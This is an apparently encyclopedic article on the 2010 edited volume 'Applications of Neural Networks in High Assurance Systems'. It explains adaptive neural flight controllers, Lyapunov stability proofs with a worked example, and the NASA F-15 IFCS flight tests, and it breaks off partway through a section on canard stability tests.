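# "Applications of Neural Networks in High Assurance Systems", edited by Johann Schumann and Yan Liu (2010)

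## The book, its editors and the problem it addresses

*Applications of Neural Networks in High Assurance Systems* is a collection of eleven research chapters on neural networks in high assurance systems, whose failure can cause loss of life or property and which therefore need evidence of safety before they go into use. Johann Schumann and Yan Liu edited the book, and Springer published it in February 2010 as volume 268 of the series Studies in Computational Intelligence. Most of the chapters deal with controllers that keep learning while they run, such as a flight controller that adjusts itself after damage to the aircraft. Such a controller is hard to approve by the usual means because it can behave differently in flight than it did when its engineers tested it.

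The book has eleven chapters, 99 illustrations and 248 pages after the front matter. Springer's web page lists twelve chapters because it includes Yu's *Erratum to: Network Complexity Analysis* (2010), a two-sentence notice correcting the author's name from Helen Yu to Xiao-Hua Yu. The computer science bibliography dblp still uses the old name in its entry for the book, *Applications of Neural Networks in High Assurance Systems 2010*.

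Both editors had worked on the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS), a NASA and Boeing programme that flew neural network controllers on a modified F-15. Schumann's background was in automated theorem proving, the writing of programs that search for logical proofs. He earned a doctorate (1991) and a habilitation (2000) in the field at the Technische Universität München. His *Curriculum vitae*, from the years before the book, lists him as a researcher in the Automated Software Engineering group at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, through the research institute RIACS. His projects there included VeriCoNN, on checking controllers that use neural networks. He was still at Ames, by then employed by the company SGT, Inc., when Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed him in *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*.

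Liu took a PhD at West Virginia University under Bojan Cukic, who is also one of the book's authors. *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (Liu, 2005) used the F-15 controller as its test case and proposed two checks that run alongside the network. One detects abnormal input data, and the other attaches a measure of trustworthiness to each output. The approach resembles a method that Schumann described to Muehlhauser from his own work on proofs. A program that finds the prime factors of a large number is hard to verify, but checking its answer only takes a multiplication, so one can verify a small checker and run it on every result. No multiplication can settle whether a flight controller's output is right, and Liu's measure gives a degree of confidence rather than the yes or no that Schumann's checker gives.

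Several other contributors had also worked with the editors. Sampath Yerramalla, Edgar Fuller and Cukic, who wrote the sixth chapter, had co-written *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* with Liu. Stephen Jacklin, co-author of the fifth chapter, and Pramod Gupta, second author of the opening survey, had co-written *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* with Schumann. A good part of the book therefore comes from people who knew the F-15 work firsthand and had a stake in it.

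### Learning controllers and a jammed tail surface

Some aircraft have two movable tail surfaces, left and right, which tilt together to raise or lower the nose. If the left one jams in flight, only the right one moves when the pilot pulls back on the stick, so the nose comes up less than it should and the aircraft also begins to roll. A conventional flight controller turns the pilot's commands into surface movements using stored numbers called gains. Engineers worked these out in advance for an aircraft in working order, so they are wrong after the jam.

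An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during operation. It compares the aircraft's actual response with the response the pilot should have got, and uses the difference to correct itself. It might move the right-hand surface further and counter the roll with the wings' ailerons. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues write that engineers want such controllers to handle catastrophic changes in a vehicle's behaviour and slow deterioration over a long mission, and to work out quickly how a changed vehicle responds.

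In the book, the adjustable part of the controller is usually a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. The network consists of simple units, or neurons. Mackall, Nelson and Schumann (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, a NASA guide written around IFCS, describe a common kind. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds up the products and passes the sum through a curve, here the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1:

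y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs to the next. For the aircraft, the inputs might be speed, altitude and the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the outputs might be coefficients for how strongly the aircraft responds to each control surface. During training, the network's outputs are compared with the correct ones for many examples, and the weights are changed to reduce the error. A well-trained network also gives good answers for inputs that lie between its examples, which engineers call generalisation. But it may not do so everywhere, and Mackall and colleagues warn that a low average error does not show that training was adequate over the whole range of conditions the network is meant to cover.

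A neural network's weights can stay fixed after training, before the network goes into use, or keep changing during operation, which is called online learning. Mackall and colleagues consider fixed networks easier to check, because their output depends only on the present input and an engineer can compute the expected answer within a known margin of error. However, a fixed network helps with the jammed tail only to the extent that someone anticipated that jam, or a similar one, and included it in the training data. A surface can stick at any angle, at any speed, and together with other damage.

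The early IFCS design used both a fixed and an online neural network. The fixed network held the known aerodynamic coefficients of the healthy aircraft, while another program estimated the same coefficients from the aircraft's actual behavior. According to *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, the online network accounted for notable discrepancies between the two sets. A lost control surface can cause such a discrepancy, but so can a noisy or broken sensor, in which case the network may learn to compensate for damage the aircraft does not have.

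Three more terms recur throughout the book: verification and validation, usually abbreviated to V&V, and certification. Verification checks that software does what its designers specified, and validation checks that it meets the real requirements. Mackall and colleagues describe these as "Build the Product Right" and "Build the Right Product". For the jammed tail, an engineer verifies that the code changes the weights exactly as the learning rule prescribes. Validation checks whether a pilot can still fly the aircraft with the tail stuck, and whether the controller adapts soon enough to be of use. Certification is a regulator's acceptance that the evidence meets the required standard. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

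The 2002 guide concentrated on networks with fixed weights. For online learning, it described what was known about one type of network. According to the guide, NASA was still looking for techniques to deal with the other types. Much of the 2010 book is about those other types.

### The argument of the opening survey

Schumann, Gupta and Liu open the volume with a nineteen-page survey of why the problem is hard. They begin with the appeal of networks, which learn and generalise and so suit problems too complex for an engineer to write down in full. They then turn to the common complaint that networks are black boxes. A network's behaviour, they write, is "scattered around its elements with little meaning to an observer". This matters because safety engineering is largely a matter of identifying and managing hazards. In ordinary flight software, an engineer worried about a jammed tail can find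 and read the lines of code that deal with it. In a network, that response is spread over all the weights, and no single weight represents the tail.

Opacity alone would not rule out testing, since one can feed a black box inputs and look at its outputs. The more serious difficulty described in the survey is continual change, which creates uncertainty and so limits what conventional validation can establish. A few years earlier, Mili, Jiang, Liu and colleagues had made a stronger claim in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, arguing that traditional testing and proving cannot certify online adaptive systems at all because such systems break the assumptions behind those methods.

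One such assumption is that the system in use is the same as the system that was tested. Suppose a controller passes every test on the ground and then flies for ten minutes with a jammed tail. Its weights now depend on everything the aircraft did in those ten minutes, and quite possibly nobody has ever tested that combination of values. To cover the possibilities, a tester would have to try whole flight histories, and there are vastly more of those than single inputs. Freezing the weights would restore the assumption, but it would also remove the ability to adapt in flight that the designers wanted from the network. The remaining options are to prove limits on what learning can do to the controller or to monitor the network in flight, and other chapters in the book take up both.

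The survey also covers the fields in which engineers had already used neural networks, with about a page for each. Aircraft control comes first, then cars, power systems and medicine, with a last group for everything else. For cars, the works that Schumann, Gupta and Liu cite include Prokhorov's 2008 article on neural control and diagnostics in the Toyota Prius, and a network by Getman, Zhou and Jammalamadaka (2007) that detects misfires in diesel engines. For power plants they cite a patent by Santoso and Petsche (2001) on estimating steam turbine blade temperatures, and for medicine a volume on networks in biomedicine that Lisboa and colleagues edited in 2000. A few entries, such as an airline marketing system from 1987, have little to do with safety.

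Some of these uses are riskier than others. An operator or another program can compare a network's estimate of blade temperature with other readings. But the output of a network inside a flight controller affects the aircraft within a fraction of a second, which rarely leaves time for anyone to intervene.

### What the volume contains

The rest of the book is narrower than the survey. Medicine has a subsection in the survey but no chapter of its own. Flight control takes up the most space, with four chapters that fill 102 of the book's 239 chapter pages. Smith, Barhorst and Urnes describe the design and flight test of the IFCS controller. Nguyen and Jacklin discuss the stability of neural network flight control and the difficulties of verifying it. Yerramalla, Fuller and Cukic write about networks that add neurons as they learn, a type that early versions of IFCS used. Annaswamy, Jang and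 Lavretsky present more general control theory, with a hypersonic vehicle as the numerical example.

Outside aviation, Djurdjanovic and colleagues borrow ideas from the immune system to find faults in car engines. Song, Weng and Gheorghiu control the pitch and depth of a submarine in shallow water, and Mehrabian and Menhaj compensate for stick-slip friction, which makes parts alternately stick and slide.

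Three further chapters are less directly about assurance. The first, *Network Complexity Analysis of Multilayer Feedforward Artificial Neural Networks* (Yu, 2010), compares methods of pruning a network, which means removing neurons and connections it does not need. A designer has to fix the size of a network before using it, and the size affects how well the network learns and generalises.

Li and Wen Yu model the blending of crude oils with neural networks. Wen Yu had already worked on the problem, including in a paper with almost the same title, De Rubio and Yu's *Modelling of crude oil blending via discrete-time neural networks* (2004). The method is clearest in Yu and Morales (2005), *Neural Modeling for Crude Oil Blending*. Under ideal mixing, the density grade of a blend is the volume-weighted average of its ingredients' grades, but real oils depart from this rule. Yu and Morales kept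 the average and trained a small network to predict only the departure. They used 730 daily records, covering two years, from a terminal of the Mexican oil company Pemex, and tested the result on 28 days from another year. The average error was 0.025, against 0.1 for a network that had to learn the whole blend and 0.6 for a least-squares fit. Their learning rule has a dead zone, a threshold below which errors do not change the network's weights, which keeps it from fitting disturbances it cannot model. This work only fitted models to past records, with no learning controller in the loop, and a poor blend mostly costs money.

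In the last chapter, *Adaptive Self-Tuning Wavelet Neural Network Controller for a Proton Exchange Membrane Fuel Cell*, Sedighizadeh and Rezazadeh (2010) present two controllers built on networks of wavelets, which are short, wave-like functions that replace the tanh curve. Membrane moisture is an important quantity to control. In simulations with and without noise, they report more precise modelling and control than with a standard network.

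Although the book is about assurance, little of it openly concerns verification and validation (V&V). Only the survey, the chapter by Smith, Barhorst and Urnes, and the chapter by Nguyen and Jacklin have headings on either, and the sections under those headings come to about 24 pages, a tenth of the book. The chapter by Smith, Barhorst and Urnes is also the only one with a section on flight tests. Three of the eight chapters without a V&V heading have a section on stability analysis, a mathematical argument that the controller's errors stay within bounds while it learns.

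## Proving that a controller stays stable while it learns

Unlike any set of tests, a proof can cover all the weights a learning controller might reach, but only if its assumptions hold. The usual method goes back to the work of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov in the late nineteenth century.

The designer first writes a reference model, a mathematical description of the response that the controlled system is meant to follow. Nguyen's *Hybrid Adaptive Flight Control with Model Inversion Adaptation* uses one equation each for an aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, with the damping and natural frequency that pilots like. The difference between the actual motion and the model's is the tracking error. A weight update law then uses this error to change the network's weights.

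The last ingredient is a Lyapunov function, a non-negative, energy-like quantity built here from the tracking error and the distance of the weights from their ideal values. If it never grows, the error and the weights both stay bounded. This works even if the ideal weights are unknown, as long as they exist.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration made for this text. A system has one state x, which might be an aircraft's roll rate, and one control input u:

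x′ = ax + u

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes. The true value of a is 1, so x grows exponentially if nobody controls it, but the designer does not know this. The reference model responds to a command r:

xₘ′ = −2xₘ + 2r

The controller is u = −kx + 2r, where the single adjustable number k stands in for all the weights of a network. Putting this into the first equation gives x′ = (1 − k)x + 2r, which matches the reference model when k = 3. The tracking error is e = x − xₘ, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

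e′ = −2e − (k − 3)x

The update law is k′ = g·x·e, where g is a positive number called the adaptive gain, which sets how fast the controller learns. If x is positive and above the model's value, k rises and the controller pushes back harder. As a Lyapunov function, take

V = e²/2 + (k − 3)²/(2g)

Its rate of change is

V′ = e·e′ + (k − 3)·k′/g = −2e² − (k − 3)xe + (k − 3)xe = −2e²

The two terms that contain the unknown k − 3 cancel, which is why this update law was chosen. The number 3 appears in V but not in the update law, so the controller can run without that number.

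Since V never grows, e and k stay bounded. The error also goes to zero. V cannot fall below zero, so the total of 2e² over all time cannot exceed V's starting value. With a bounded command, e also cannot change abruptly, so it cannot keep producing short spikes forever. This last step is Barbalat's lemma. Campbell, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Parameter Estimation for a Hybrid Adaptive Flight Controller*, apply the same reasoning to an aircraft with a neural network. They find that the error goes to zero if the network can represent the unknown part of the aircraft's behaviour exactly, and otherwise only stays bounded.

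The proof guarantees much less about k. Suppose the command is zero and a gust sets x to 1 while k is still 0. Then x grows until k passes 1, and after that x decays to zero. Learning slows as x shrinks, because k′ is proportional to x, and k settles at 1 + √(1 + g). That is about 2.4 when g = 1 and 10 when g = 80. Both controllers bring x back to zero, but neither finds the ideal k of 3.

The weights reach their ideal values only with persistent excitation, meaning inputs that keep varying enough to reveal every unknown. In the example, a constant nonzero command is enough because there is only one unknown. A network with dozens of weights needs much more varied inputs, and an aircraft in steady cruise provides few of them.

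### Delays and unmodelled dynamics

The proof assumes that x′ = ax + u describes the system completely. In a real aircraft, sensors, computers and actuators all take time. Suppose that learning has stopped, so k is fixed, and that the measurement of x reaches the controller τ seconds late:

x′(t) = ax(t) − kx(t − τ) + 2r(t)

At the edge of stability, x oscillates at a constant size and some frequency ω. Substituting such an oscillation gives k·cos(ωτ) = a and k·sin(ωτ) = ω. Solving these for τ gives the delay margin, the longest delay that the loop tolerates before it becomes unstable:

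τ = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

The margin is about 0.44 seconds at k = 3 and 0.15 seconds at k = 10. The Lyapunov proof holds equally for both values, and it gives no reason to avoid the high adaptive gain that raised k to 10.

Delays, structural bending and actuator lag are examples of unmodelled dynamics, real behaviour that the designer's equations leave out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985) how badly these dynamics could affect the adaptive controllers of the time. All the stability proofs for those controllers assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between input and output. Real hardware always adds some lag that the designer has not counted, so the assumption never quite holds.

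Rohrs and colleagues simulated a system much like the worked example, with two extra, well-damped modes that responded about fifteen times faster than the part the designer knew about. A command oscillating at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the output lagged by half a cycle, made the system unstable, but a slightly larger command at 8 radians per second did not. They then held the command constant and added a small oscillation at 8 radians per second to the output. The output seemed to settle, but one of the controller's parameters kept drifting until the system became unstable. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect.

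The worked example shows how such drift arises. Suppose the command is zero and the sensor reads x + d, where d is a constant offset. The controller drives the reading toward zero but leaves a remainder of −d/(k − 1). Because the command is zero, the update law squares the reading, so k can only rise, whatever the sign of d. With d = 1 and g = 1, k takes about four minutes to go from 3 to 10, where a loop with a delay of 0.15 seconds is already unstable. An offset a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long. Rohrs and colleagues likewise found that the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. Filtering the disturbance would therefore only postpone the failure.

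Persistent excitation can counter the drift, but it has to consist mainly of slow signals, because fast ones excite the dynamics that the model omits. In an MIT report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) had concluded that these algorithms were unusable in practice, because the physical system would eventually become unstable. The milder 1985 version calls instability likely if engineers use the algorithms exactly as published, and recommends "safety nets" such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström gave the rule of thumb "don't fit a model to bad data" and suggested monitoring the excitation and turning off the adaptation when the excitation is poor.

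### A damping term and its cost

Another remedy is to add a term to the update law that pulls the weights back towards zero. In 1987 Narendra and Annaswamy, the second of whom is also an author in the book, proposed a version called error modification, or e-modification, in which the pull is proportional to the size of the error. In the worked example the law becomes

k′ = g(xe − μ|e|k)

where μ is a small positive number. With the same sensor offset of 1 and μ = 0.1, k now settles near 3.7 instead of rising without limit, and the delay margin stays above a third of a second.

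The cost appears in the Lyapunov function, whose rate of change is now

V′ = −2e² − μ|e|k(k − 3)

When k lies between 0 and 3, the new term is positive and V may grow. The worst case is k = 1.5, so V is certain to fall only while |e| is larger than 1.125μ, or about 0.11 here. Even without a disturbance, the proof therefore no longer guarantees that the error vanishes, only that it ends up within a bound. A stronger pull loosens that bound.

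Nguyen's paper on hybrid control contains the same argument for a full aircraft model. Its update law is

W′ = −Γ(ΨeᵀPB + μ‖eᵀPB‖W)

Here W holds the weights, Ψ the network's inputs and Γ the adaptive gains, while P and B are matrices from the error dynamics. The minus sign appears because Nguyen defines the error the other way round, as the model's value minus the aircraft's. Rysdyk and Calise developed this law in 1998, and their method was the basis of the controller NASA flew on the F-15. According to Nguyen, raising the gains Γ improves tracking but makes the system less robust, while raising μ does the opposite.

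In *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain*, Nguyen tried to reduce this trade-off with a damping term that depends on how strongly the inputs excite the network. The term was meant to allow fast learning without rapid oscillations in the weights. In simulations of a damaged transport aircraft, the modified controller followed the reference model and kept a sufficient delay margin. The proof still shows only that the error stays bounded, not that it goes to zero.

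### Putting numbers on the margins

Engineers usually approve a conventional controller partly on its stability margins, such as the delay margin above. The formula for that margin applies only while k is fixed. When k is changing, the system is nonlinear, and Nguyen points out that no standard tool exists for calculating its margins. Earlier work had shown that adaptive controllers could stay stable despite some delay and some unmodelled dynamics, but did not give explicit limits. *Robust Adaptive Control Revisited* (Annaswamy, Jang and Lavretsky, 2010), the book's second chapter, presents "a first attempt" at giving them.

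Annaswamy, Jang and Lavretsky deal with delays by replacing the exact delay with a Padé approximation, a ratio of two polynomials that behaves much like a delay and is easier to handle in a proof. They use first-order and second-order versions. In the worked example, with k fixed at 3, the first-order approximation gives a delay margin of 0.50 seconds and the second-order one gives 0.436, while the exact value is 0.435. The first-order approximation therefore overestimates the safe delay by about 15 per cent.

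The chapter also derives margins for nonlinearity, meaning how far the system may depart from the linear equations the controller was designed for, using the hypersonic vehicle as the example. The bounds are semi-global, meaning they hold only for starting conditions within a limited region. This restriction matters for a damaged aircraft because the damage may throw it far from its intended motion before the controller has learned anything.

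Annaswamy, Jang and Lavretsky checked their predictions in a flight simulation. In his doctoral thesis, Jang derived a delay margin from a Lyapunov function and compared it with simulations of a transport aircraft. He also searched numerically for less conservative margins. A margin of this type is a delay that the controller can certainly tolerate, but the true limit may be much higher. Underestimating the limit is safer than overestimating it, but a very low guaranteed margin could rule out a controller that works well.

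Annaswamy and Lavretsky later removed the restriction on starting conditions for one class of systems. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses projection, a rule that keeps the adjustable parameters within a preset range. In the worked example, the rule could be that k may never exceed 5. The result covers unmodelled dynamics in linear systems whose full state can be measured by sensors. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, also gives computable margins that hold from any starting condition, again for linear systems with a measurable state. A badly damaged aircraft may well be neither linear nor fully measurable.

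### Learning with a lower gain

*Stability, Convergence, and Verification and Validation Challenges of Neural Net Adaptive Flight Control* (Nguyen and Jacklin, 2010), the fifth chapter, analyses the stability and convergence of the learning law and examines how unmodelled dynamics affect it. It then proposes two improvements, both using recursive least squares. The explanation below relies on related papers by Nguyen and by Campbell and colleagues, whose details may differ from the chapter's.

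The update laws described so far respond only to the present error. Recursive least squares finds the values that best fit all the measurements so far and revises them with each new measurement. It also keeps a matrix that records which combinations of inputs have already occurred, so it learns quickly from unfamiliar combinations and slowly from familiar ones.

Nguyen and Jacklin first use this method in a direct adaptive controller, which changes its commands without identifying what has happened to the aircraft. They also propose a hybrid, in which an indirect part estimates the aircraft's changed dynamics and corrects the model the controller uses to calculate its surface movements. The direct part then handles only the remaining error, so it can work with a lower adaptive gain. Campbell and colleagues explain that a high gain reduces the error quickly but produces rapid commands that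 can push actuators to their limits or set off vibrations in the structure, and the stability margins are "effectively lost".

The estimates from recursive least squares can drift towards values that are physically wrong if the inputs do not vary enough. Even with enough variation, its covariance matrix shrinks over time and learning almost stops, which is a serious drawback if the tail jams an hour into the flight. Campbell and colleagues therefore compared seven known modifications of the method in simulation. Nguyen reports better tracking with the hybrid controller in simulations of a damaged transport aircraft and in a study with pilots in a flight simulator.

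Engineers are still working on the same design. In *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft*, Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez (2026) control the pitch rate of a Cessna Citation X with recursive least squares, a neural network and a conventional controller with fixed gains. The network's update law includes e-modification. To keep the least-squares estimator learning, they reset its matrix when its predictions become too inaccurate. One set of gains worked in all 64 cruise conditions they tried, and the controller also handled gusts, moderate turbulence and an elevator at half its normal effectiveness.

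All of this was in simulation, without a pilot. Andrianantara and colleagues also faced the old trade-off. Raising the network's gain and learning rate improved tracking in calm air, but setting them too high could make the controller diverge in gusts or turbulence. Although their paper includes a Lyapunov proof, they still had to find suitable gains by trial and error in simulation.

A computer can do part of the search for a proof. In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari analysed a direct adaptive controller of the NASA type, using Matlab scripts supplied by Jacklin. Tiwari fixed the general form of a Lyapunov-like function and of the assumptions about the aircraft, and a program then searched for coefficients that made the proof work. The resulting function is a certificate that others can check. But the model left out actuator lag and delay, so the certificate,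 like a proof by hand, does not cover them. The tools of the time also sometimes could not handle models with as few as five variables.

### Growing networks, submarines and friction

The proofs above assume a fixed number of weights, so they don't apply to networks that add nodes as they learn. Each new node adds weights to the Lyapunov function, which can then jump upwards even if the update law would have made it fall. *Dynamic Allocation in Neural Networks for Adaptive Controllers* (Yerramalla, Fuller and Cukic, 2010) examines the preliminary question of whether such a network puts its new nodes in sensible places when the data keep changing.

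The chapter's example is the early IFCS network, called Dynamic Cell Structures. Its nodes are spread across the space of possible inputs, and each has a resource value, a running measure of the error near it. The network adds nodes where this value is high. Yerramalla, Fuller and Cukic find that this process is "not fully robust" if it depends only on resource values or on the connections between nodes. They propose a rule that also uses the data themselves, and demonstrate it on data from a flight control simulator. The rule improves how the network represents its inputs, but this does not prove that an aircraft with such a network is stable.

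The chapters on submarines and friction follow the standard pattern of a Lyapunov argument and a simulation. *Pitch-depth control of submarine operating in shallow water via neuro-adaptive approach* (Song, Weng and Gheorghiu, 2010) controls a submarine whose speed and centre of gravity change, using two neural units to compensate for disturbances and model errors. Mehrabian and Menhaj also use two networks, one to model the machine and one to control it, without prior training or a conventional backup controller. They prove that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded, and do not require the first network to model the machine accurately everywhere. In their simulations, the controller eliminated the effect of stick-slip friction on the machine's performance.

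## Testing and monitoring a learning controller, and the F-15 flights

A stability proof covers only what its equations describe, so the IFCS team also had to test its controller in simulators and in the air. The book's fourth chapter, *Design and Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight Control System* (Smith, Barhorst and Urnes, 2010), discusses the team's V&V problems, how the team overcame them and which ones remained. The details below come from papers about the same aircraft by NASA engineers and test pilots, and the chapter cites two of these papers.

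### The second-generation controller

The early IFCS design tried to identify how a damaged aircraft's aerodynamics had changed. The second-generation controller, which flew with its network switched on in 2006, skipped this step and responded directly to tracking errors. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, explains how this controller worked.

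The pilot's stick movement first passes through a reference model. For roll, the model is

τp′ + p = Kδ

where δ is the stick position, p the roll rate the pilot should get, K the roll rate per inch of stick, and τ the time the roll takes to build up. The next step, dynamic inversion, works backwards from the desired motion to the control surfaces. If a simplified onboard model describes the aircraft as x′ = Ax + Bu, with x the motion and u the surface positions, then in the simplest case the surfaces that produce a desired acceleration x′_c are

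u = B⁻¹(x′_c − Ax)

A jammed tail surface makes the stored B wrong, so the aircraft does not accelerate as calculated. Conventional feedback corrects small errors of this kind, and the neural network is meant to correct the large ones.

The controller used three sigma-pi networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw. A sigma-pi network normally multiplies its inputs together in various combinations and adds up the weighted products. To keep the number of weights small, the IFCS engineers left out the products between inputs, so each network calculated a plain weighted sum. Its weights changed up to 80 times a second under a learning rule with error modification. Each network was therefore closer to a set of self-adjusting gains than to the layered networks in most of the book, and this later made it much easier to find out what had gone wrong.

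### Validation and verification on the ground

Smith, Barhorst and Urnes divide the validation of requirements into system stability, aeroservoelastic margin, handling qualities and nonlinear behaviour. The aeroservoelastic margin is the margin against vibrations in which the controller, the airflow and the bending structure reinforce one another.

This requirement shaped the design. The first version of the controller had high gains and coped so well with simulated failures that the network played only a minor role, but it left too little margin against structural vibration. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that lowering the gains made robustness to failures much harder to achieve and gave the network a much larger role. The engineers then had to tune the controller extensively, often in a simulator with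 a pilot, to make it work across its range of speeds and altitudes. Bomben and colleagues admit that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe how NASA verified the software for a later version of the controller. Engineers drew the controller as a block diagram, and a program translated the diagram into C code. They ran the same test case on the diagram, on the C code and on the flight hardware connected to a simulator. The hardware results never matched the others exactly, because the aircraft's data bus carried 16-bit numbers and the software used 64-bit ones, so the engineers accepted differences within a tolerance.

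The team also wrote a test for every requirement. Each requirement stated something the software "shall" do, and both the tester and a witness judged whether the software passed. Each failure led to a discrepancy report. The team corrected some faults and flew with others that it considered minor.

These tests provide much less evidence about whether the learning rule will find good weights while a pilot is also reacting to the aircraft.

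### Safeguards in the air

The network ran on a single research processor with no backup, so the team had to assume that its output could be badly wrong. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe limits on the size of the weights, which restricted how far learning could change the controller, and dead zones, which turned off learning when errors were below a threshold. Engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulation of a healthy aircraft and set each threshold at 120 per cent of the errors they observed, so that the errors of ordinary flying were too small to trigger learning.

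Safety monitors in the flight-critical processor could switch the network off and return the aircraft to its conventional control laws. Larson and colleagues worried most about a hardover, a command that rapidly drives a control surface to one side and holds it there. Fixed limits on the aircraft's motion did not give enough protection. In one simulated pitch hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, six times the force of gravity, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never disengaged the network.

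The team therefore added a "floating limiter", a window that slowly follows the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter slows it and stops the learning. If the command stays at the edge for a fraction of a second, the limiter disengages the network. In the simulated pitch hardover, the limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g. According to Bomben and colleagues, it did not interfere with normal flying, though it disengaged the network a few times when the pilots flew aggressively.

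The limiter's settings depended on the type and size of the failure. They were tight before the failure, changed for a three-second transition and then changed again. The team could do this because it triggered the failures itself and knew about them in advance, which would not be possible with a real jam.

### Flying with a frozen tail surface

For the main test, the flight computer froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces. It held the surface at its trim position, which keeps the aircraft in level flight, or 2 or 4 degrees from it. Pulling the stick back then produced only half the usual pitching force, and without adaptation the aircraft rolled faster than it pitched.

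Two pilots flew in formation with an F-18 at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. They deliberately moved out of position, returned to it (gross acquisition) and then held it precisely (fine tracking), with increasing aggressiveness. To get a good result in fine tracking, a pilot had to keep the F-18's wingtip lined up with a small area around its canopy 75 per cent of the time.

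After each task the pilot gave a rating on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Ratings of 1 to 3 are satisfactory, 4 to 6 are acceptable, and 7 to 9 mean the aircraft is controllable but has major deficiencies. In the table, the first number in each pair is for gross acquisition and the second is for fine tracking. With adaptation on, Pilot B rated fine tracking separately for pitch and roll.

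| Left stabilator | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | A | 2, 2 | not rated |
| Working | B | 3, 2 | not rated |
| Frozen at trim | A | 6, 5 at first; later 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Frozen at trim | B | 4, 4 | 4, then 4 in pitch and 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | A | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 4, 3 | 3, then 4 in pitch and 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
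| 4 degrees from trim | B | 4, 3 | 4, then 4 in both |

NASA had asked the team to improve the handling of the failed aircraft by one full band on the rating scale. This was hardly possible for Pilot A, whose ratings without adaptation were all satisfactory after his first attempt. The pilots had unconsciously learned to compensate for the failure by moving the stick diagonally. This made the network's benefit hard to measure, and it may also have affected what the network learned, because the pilots were now commanding pitch and roll together. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not practised on the smaller failures.

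Adaptation helped in some ways. It generally improved the pitch response, and with the surface 2 degrees from trim, Pilot A said the aircraft felt less sluggish and reported, "I don't feel the coupling". From the flight data, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes calculated that the network had in this case reduced the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30 per cent for stick movements near the aircraft's natural frequency.

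Pilot B's two ratings of 7 came from a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft and keep the motion going. Results were also mixed in a second task, aiming a gunsight at an F-18 in a 3 g turn. With the surface frozen at trim, Pilot A's rating for gross acquisition improved from 5 to 3 with adaptation, but with the surface 2 degrees from trim, Pilot B rated the aircraft worse with adaptation in both pitch and roll.

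### How a dead zone blocked the correction

To find the cause of the roll oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights recorded at the end of each formation task and held them constant in a linear model of the aircraft. They could then change one weight at a time. In Pilot B's two bad cases, the roll response dropped sharply for stick movements faster than about 4 or 5 radians per second.

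Most of this came from a single weight in the pitch network, which fed roll motion into the pitch command. The weight reduced the pitching that roll commands caused. Setting it to zero in the model made the roll response look normal again, but the unwanted pitching returned.

Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50 also restored the roll response, with no apparent drawback. The network had not made this change in flight because formation flying mostly produces pitch errors, and the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. The dead zone, which was meant to keep the network from learning too much, also kept it from correcting a fault that learning had introduced.

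Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, trace the trouble further back, to one of the network's inputs. This input was the output of the conventional feedback, which the controller calculated from the same tracking error that drove the learning. The input and the error usually had the same sign, so their product pushed the weight in one direction, much as a constant sensor offset does in the drift examples of Rohrs and colleagues. A delay of about 0.05 seconds between the network and the flight computer added errors that learning could not remove. The designers needed weight limits and large dead zones to restrain the weight's growth.

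The redesigned controller no longer used that input. It had one dead zone per axis. The old controller had six for roll, seven for pitch and ten for yaw, and some blocked nearly everything while others let nearly everything through. The new one also learned more slowly during large commands, let unused weights decay and used the sideslip angle to control yaw. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the average rating for fine tracking was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the old network and 3 with the new one. In banking manoeuvres, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive pilot rating would need more data. The engineers had also redesigned the network after seeing how the old one failed in this same test.

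### Weights that did not settle

Other flights tested a loss of stability. This F-15's canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, move with the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. The team could make the aircraft less stable by changing or reversing that movement. In 2006 the effect was milder than the simulator had predicted, so later flights used stronger settings.

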